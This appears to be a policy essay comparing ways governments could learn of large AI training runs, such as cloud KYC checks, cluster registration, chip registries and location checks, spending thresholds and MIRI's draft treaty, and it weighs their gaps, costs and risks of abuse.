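- A foreign defence ministry trains on its own machines, using chips made in its own country.
- An Emirati company rents 10,000 H100s in Malaysia. The November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't cover this customer.
- A developer rents about 2,700 H100s from each of twelve American providers for 90 days.

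Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three American state laws clearly requires notice of any of these runs.

### Customer checks by cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks from companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The provider would convert the chip-hours it already bills into operations and keep a running total for each customer. Warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to start the checks. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

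A corporate customer would have to give its directors' names, proof of incorporation and a general description of the planned work. It would also have to give the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner. Egan and Heim expected this to be easy because a US rule due in January 2024 would make companies disclose their owners. The Treasury exempted American companies from that rule in March 2025, so providers would now have to do more of the work themselves.

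Under the proposal, providers report a customer to the government only if the customer matches a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs include close ties to a country of concern, an unclear source of funds, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. A well-known investor with a documented fortune could show none of these signs and go unreported. A government that wants to know about all large runs should require a report on every customer above the threshold. Providers would then also not have to judge who is risky.

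To find training runs divided among them, providers would have to compare their customers. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended that they share information about customers approaching the threshold. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals. One possible solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

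The level at which sharing begins determines how many providers a developer would need to stay below it. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If sharing started at the 50% warning, a developer could divide a run of that size among three providers and stay below the warning level at each. If the threshold were 10²⁵ and sharing still started at the 50% warning, the same run would require 21 providers. Reporting every customer above 10²⁴ FLOP, the level suggested earlier for detecting divided runs, would raise the number to more than 100.

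Heim and Egan also suggested collecting the total compute rented to each region every six months. These totals wouldn't identify a customer, but a sudden rise in small rentals from one country could be a sign of structuring.

Companies may ignore reporting rules that aren't enforced, as US banks did. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim therefore recommend substantial penalties for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them.

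One advantage of KYC checks over chip sales controls is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall an exported chip. But the checks don't apply to the Texas investor, who has no provider. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of also treating companies that use their own chips as compute providers, and note that this would probably need new legal authority.

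### Registration of large clusters

A registration rule applies to the owner of the hardware before any training begins. Executive Order 14110 briefly imposed such a rule, but only on clusters equivalent to at least about 101,000 H100s. The next table compares that threshold with three smaller ones, using August 2026 server prices, 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. The last column divides the world's 15 million H100-equivalents by each threshold to give the maximum number of clusters that could have to register.

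| Registration size | Price of the servers | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP just below that size | Maximum number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | $0.5–0.6 million | 500 years | 940,000 |
| 800 H100s | $25–32 million | 10 years | 19,000 |
| 8,000 H100s | $250–320 million | 1 year | 1,900 |
| 101,000 H100s | $3.2–4.0 billion | 29 days | 150 |

A government that wants to know about every cluster able to cross the American threshold within a year should set the registration limit at about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 800 for the European threshold. The number of registrations would be far below the maximum possible, because large companies put many more chips than the limit in each cluster.

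At either size, the Texas investor would have to register. The entry would give the owner, location and number of chips, and officials could then ask what the cluster is for. The rule should count chips across all of an owner's sites, since otherwise the investor could put 5,000 chips in each of two halls and stay below the higher limit. It should also require registrants to name beneficial owners, for the same reason as in KYC checks.

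Registration requires the owner to do little more than fill in a form. The government takes on a security risk, because a list of the country's most valuable computing sites would interest spies and saboteurs. A register also leaves out tenants, so in the divided run it would list any of the twelve providers with enough chips, but not their common customer.

The limit of 16 H100s comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The treaty would require monitoring of training above 10²² FLOP and ban it above 10²⁴, so it needs a much lower registration limit than a rule with a 10²⁶ threshold. Sixteen H100s perform 10²² operations in 18 days but take five years to reach 10²⁴. The cluster limit and the training cap are therefore consistent, unlike the two conditions for foreign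 cloud customers in Executive Order 14110. MIRI has since added a limit on memory, which makes it harder to divide a run among unregistered clusters.

Registration under the treaty would require owners to move larger clusters into monitored facilities and governments to find the chips that companies had already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these older chips matter even if new production soon exceeds them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. That is correct for a cap, since a hidden run needs the same number of chips however many others governments are watching.

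### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The seller files the first entry, and each later owner updates it on resale. Officials could then see a buyer accumulating chips before installing them in a cluster. If the registry covered domestic sales, the Texas investor's company would appear in it. A registry would be less useful against smugglers, who already falsify sale records, so proponents want a way to verify each chip's actual location.

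The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, addresses chip location but would not create a full registry. Exporters would have to track where their advanced chips are once they leave the country, or keep checking that none are missing (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Commerce Department would set the rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). As of 9 December, it was not yet law, but it was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

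An early text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods. An exporter could arrange regular audits at the customer's site. An American company that kept secure control of its chips could certify that none were missing. The third was a "ping" from a trusted server at a known location.

A ping measures a chip's distance from a server by timing how long the chip takes to return a signed reply to the server's message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after one millisecond comes from a chip no more than about 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem more distant, but can't make the signal travel faster. To make the chip seem closer, the owner would have to copy its secret key to a computer near the server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*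 criticises a draft of the bill for leaving open what happens if someone breaks the chip's protected software or fakes its signals.

Industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100s. It also says opponents can't reasonably demand proof that tracking works at global scale while opposing the deployment that would provide it.

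Nvidia then weakened the industry's case by announcing on 30 November that AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips and uses server readings and signal delays to judge whether they are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. At that accuracy, they can distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not always a chip in Johor from one in Singapore.

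The bill would be cheap for the government. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expected it to require ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. But it would help only against diversion. A location check would confirm that the Emirati company's chips are in Malaysia but provide no information about the tenant, and it wouldn't apply to chips that stay in Texas.

To learn how much training a chip has done, a government would need a meter inside it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, and describes three designs for such a meter:

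- Chipmakers could adapt the performance counters already in the H100. This is the cheapest option and the least secure, because engineers built the counters for debugging and an owner can reach them through the chip's firmware.
- They could scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each of which stops working when a licensed allowance runs out. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.
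- They could put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to check everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. A programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then by mid-2032 about 19 H100s running for a year could train a model as capable as one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP models. Metering will therefore arrive too late to stop the spread of today's abilities, though it may suit a treaty about future frontier runs.

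### Duties that follow the developer's spending

A law can also attach duties to a company or person instead of a model. The three state laws partly do this with their revenue test, and New York's original law did it with a $100 million threshold for compute spending. At spring 2026 rental prices, each of the four runs would cost well over that amount.

A threshold based on a developer's total spending would cover work that a compute count for one model leaves out, such as a series of models that are each below the compute threshold. If the law also counted spending on experiments and inference, a developer couldn't avoid the law's duties by training a private teacher model and releasing only its student. The law could still apply strict duties to particular models once a developer met the spending threshold.

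The rule has to specify how to count the cost of chips that a developer owns. The Texas investor would spend only about $8 million on electricity during the run and could argue that buying the chips was an investment, not a training cost. Valuing the chip-hours at the market rental price avoids this. The rule should also combine the spending of affiliates and of people acting in concert, so that an investor can't split the cost among several companies.

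A dollar limit also becomes outdated, because better algorithms keep reducing the price of a given ability. It would still cover the leading companies, because they spend more each year. Its main weakness is that officials depend on the developer's accounts. Tax and audit records could help them check a listed company, but few outsiders see a private laboratory's accounts. A spending rule is therefore a good way to decide who should have safety duties, but it is unlikely to reveal a developer who wants to stay hidden.

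### An agreement among states

None of these laws would bind the foreign defence ministry. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Those responsible for AI hardware would report their computation to their own government and to the agency. Later, the hardware would send usage figures directly to the agency. Members would agree on limits, which the agency could lower as algorithms improved. They would also restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that did not join.

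MIRI's draft treaty is stricter because it is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the developer of a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its code, data and estimated compute to a technical body. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run, and the body could pause it. Further training of an existing model would be capped lower, at 10²³ FLOP. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make most decisions, and either country could veto them. A member could leave after 12 months' notice.

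The cap is low by current standards. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much compute, and Llama 3.1 405B about 38 times. Renting the compute for a run at the cap costs about $2 million, so the treaty would ban training that thousands of companies can afford. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks through inspections. They consider these drawbacks less serious than the risk of human extinction. Readers who think that risk is remote will disagree, but governments could use the same verification scheme with a much higher cap or with only a reporting requirement.

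MIRI also suggests reaching the treaty gradually. In an early stage, the United States and China would tell each other in advance about major training runs. That step alone would address the lack of information about state projects without halting any training. Each government would still have to trust the other's declarations or check them with intelligence and inspections, and either could leave out a military run.

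MIRI argues that a coalition can be effective without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, in response to critics who say that countries outside an agreement would carry on. This argument is convincing for countries that import their chips, but it would fail if China stayed out, because Huawei already makes enough chips for many runs above the American threshold. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

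### The four cases under each design

The table shows whether officials would learn of each run. It assumes that the United States adopts the stronger versions of the national designs, in which beneficial owners are named and each customer's or owner's compute is added together.

| Design | Private owner in Texas | Foreign defence ministry | Emirati tenant in Malaysia | Run divided among twelve US providers |
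|---|---|---|---|---|
| KYC checks with shared reports from 10²⁴ FLOP | No, as there is no provider | No | Only if the Malaysian provider has to report | Yes, if all twelve take part |
| Registration from 8,000 H100-equivalents | Yes, the owner and chips but not the run | No | No | No, only the larger providers register |
| Registry of all US chip sales and exports | Yes, the buyer and chips but not the run | No, as the chips are domestic | Names the provider, not the tenant | Names the providers, not the customer |
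| Chip Security Act | No | No | Confirms only where the chips are | No |
| Duty above $100 million in compute spending | Yes, if the developer is honest | No | Only if the law reaches the company | Yes, if the developer is honest |
| Agreement to report runs | Only if US law requires the owner to report | Yes, if the state joins and is honest | Only if a member's law covers the run | Only if US law requires a report |
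| MIRI's draft treaty | Bans the run and requires the owner to register | Bans the run if the state joins | Bans the run if Malaysia joins | Bans the run |

No national design clearly covers more than two of the cases. A spending duty covers two, but it relies on the developer's own account. Registration and KYC checks together cover the same two and also give officials other parties' records to compare with that account. These records come from the chip seller and landlord in the Texas case, and from the twelve providers in the divided run. A government that can pass only limited new legislation would therefore learn most from registration and KYC checks, which can use the same definition of a beneficial owner and the same office.

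To learn of the Emirati tenant's training run, the United States would need Malaysia's cooperation or a condition on the supply of chips. BIS already makes exporters list certain remote users when it licenses chips for China. A similar condition for Malaysian data centres, covering every customer that uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP, would reveal this run. But Malaysia and the UAE might both resent an American demand for information about business between them.

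### Privacy and small providers

Customer checks would give providers the home addresses and identity numbers of wealthy people, and shared reports would show how much compute a company was using. A competitor could learn a lot about the company's plans from those figures. Egan and Heim reply that providers wouldn't need to look at anyone's code or data. This addresses the most sensitive material, but someone could still steal the ownership records. A high threshold is the better protection because it keeps most people out of the records.

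The reports would also overstate the compute used in some training runs. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute over a whole project as in the final training run, so some customers would be questioned even though they had no model above the threshold.

Cloud companies object to the cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost US institutions about $40.7 billion in 2022, but reply that a compute scheme would cover far fewer customers. Their reply is weaker for a reporting limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would affect more providers, including smaller ones. Even so, a provider needs about 80 H100s to perform that many operations in a year, or 40 if the customer uses 8-bit arithmetic. A law could therefore exempt providers with fewer than 40 H100-equivalents and lose almost no reports. This would exempt most of the web hosts that protested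 against the 2024 proposal.

### Lost sales and foreign chips

Stricter rules might drive customers away from American suppliers. Heim and Egan acknowledge that developers might rent compute in less regulated countries, and that US cloud companies might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign owners. In 2023 they therefore opposed a general ban on Chinese customers and favoured restrictions on named companies and common standards among allies.

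CSIS warns that badly designed requirements for location checks could erode the trust on which American dominance of the chip market depends. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). To limit this risk, the Chip Security Act requires the Commerce Department to make sure that the mechanisms don't create security weaknesses, and postpones more intrusive ones until after a study.

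Location checks mainly put Nvidia's sales outside China at risk, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, as Faisal reports. Buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia can switch only if another supplier has enough chips, and Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. A large shift is therefore unlikely for now, but it would become more likely if Chinese production grew quickly. Nvidia would then lose sales, and the registry would not cover the Chinese chips that buyers switched to.

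Domestic know-your-customer (KYC) checks are less likely to push developers abroad. A developer who moves a large training run to another country to avoid an identity check has to accept slower access, foreign law and perhaps worse security, which seems hardly worthwhile for anyone without something to hide.

### Government power

Rules about compute give governments information and control that they could abuse. A state could use a register of clusters to favour friendly companies or punish critics. Most proposals also exempt government agencies, so officials would know what private laboratories own while the public learned nothing new about government projects. MIRI's proposed treaty would add restrictions on AI research, tracking of researchers and, as a last resort, military action against a site developing superintelligence. It would also give two governments a veto over a technology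 that every other country uses.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards, and point out that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research. Their comparison of the two dangers supports the treaty only for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. One can defend a register of clusters worth $250 million or more without it, because the register would affect few people and ban nothing.

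Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, raises a broader objection. AI runs on the same chips, networks and software as much other computing, so he argues that a regulator who governs compute to control AI will end up governing all distributed computing.

Proponents reply that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that are easy to distinguish from ordinary computers. According to MIRI's summary, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so nearly all homes fall below even the treaty's limit of 16 H100s. This is a good answer today, but Scher and colleagues themselves warn that if algorithms keep improving, consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and that monitoring those computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked. They therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware.

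Mueller's objection applies sooner if the government lowers its limit to keep up with better algorithms. Suppose a register starts at 8,000 H100s and the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. To keep covering that ability, the limit would have to fall to 16 H100s in less than six years and to a single H100 in just over eight. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the limit would reach a single H100 in about four years. A legislature can avoid supervising ordinary computers by leaving the limit unchanged, but the register would then stop covering new models with today's abilities and record only those who train at the largest scale.
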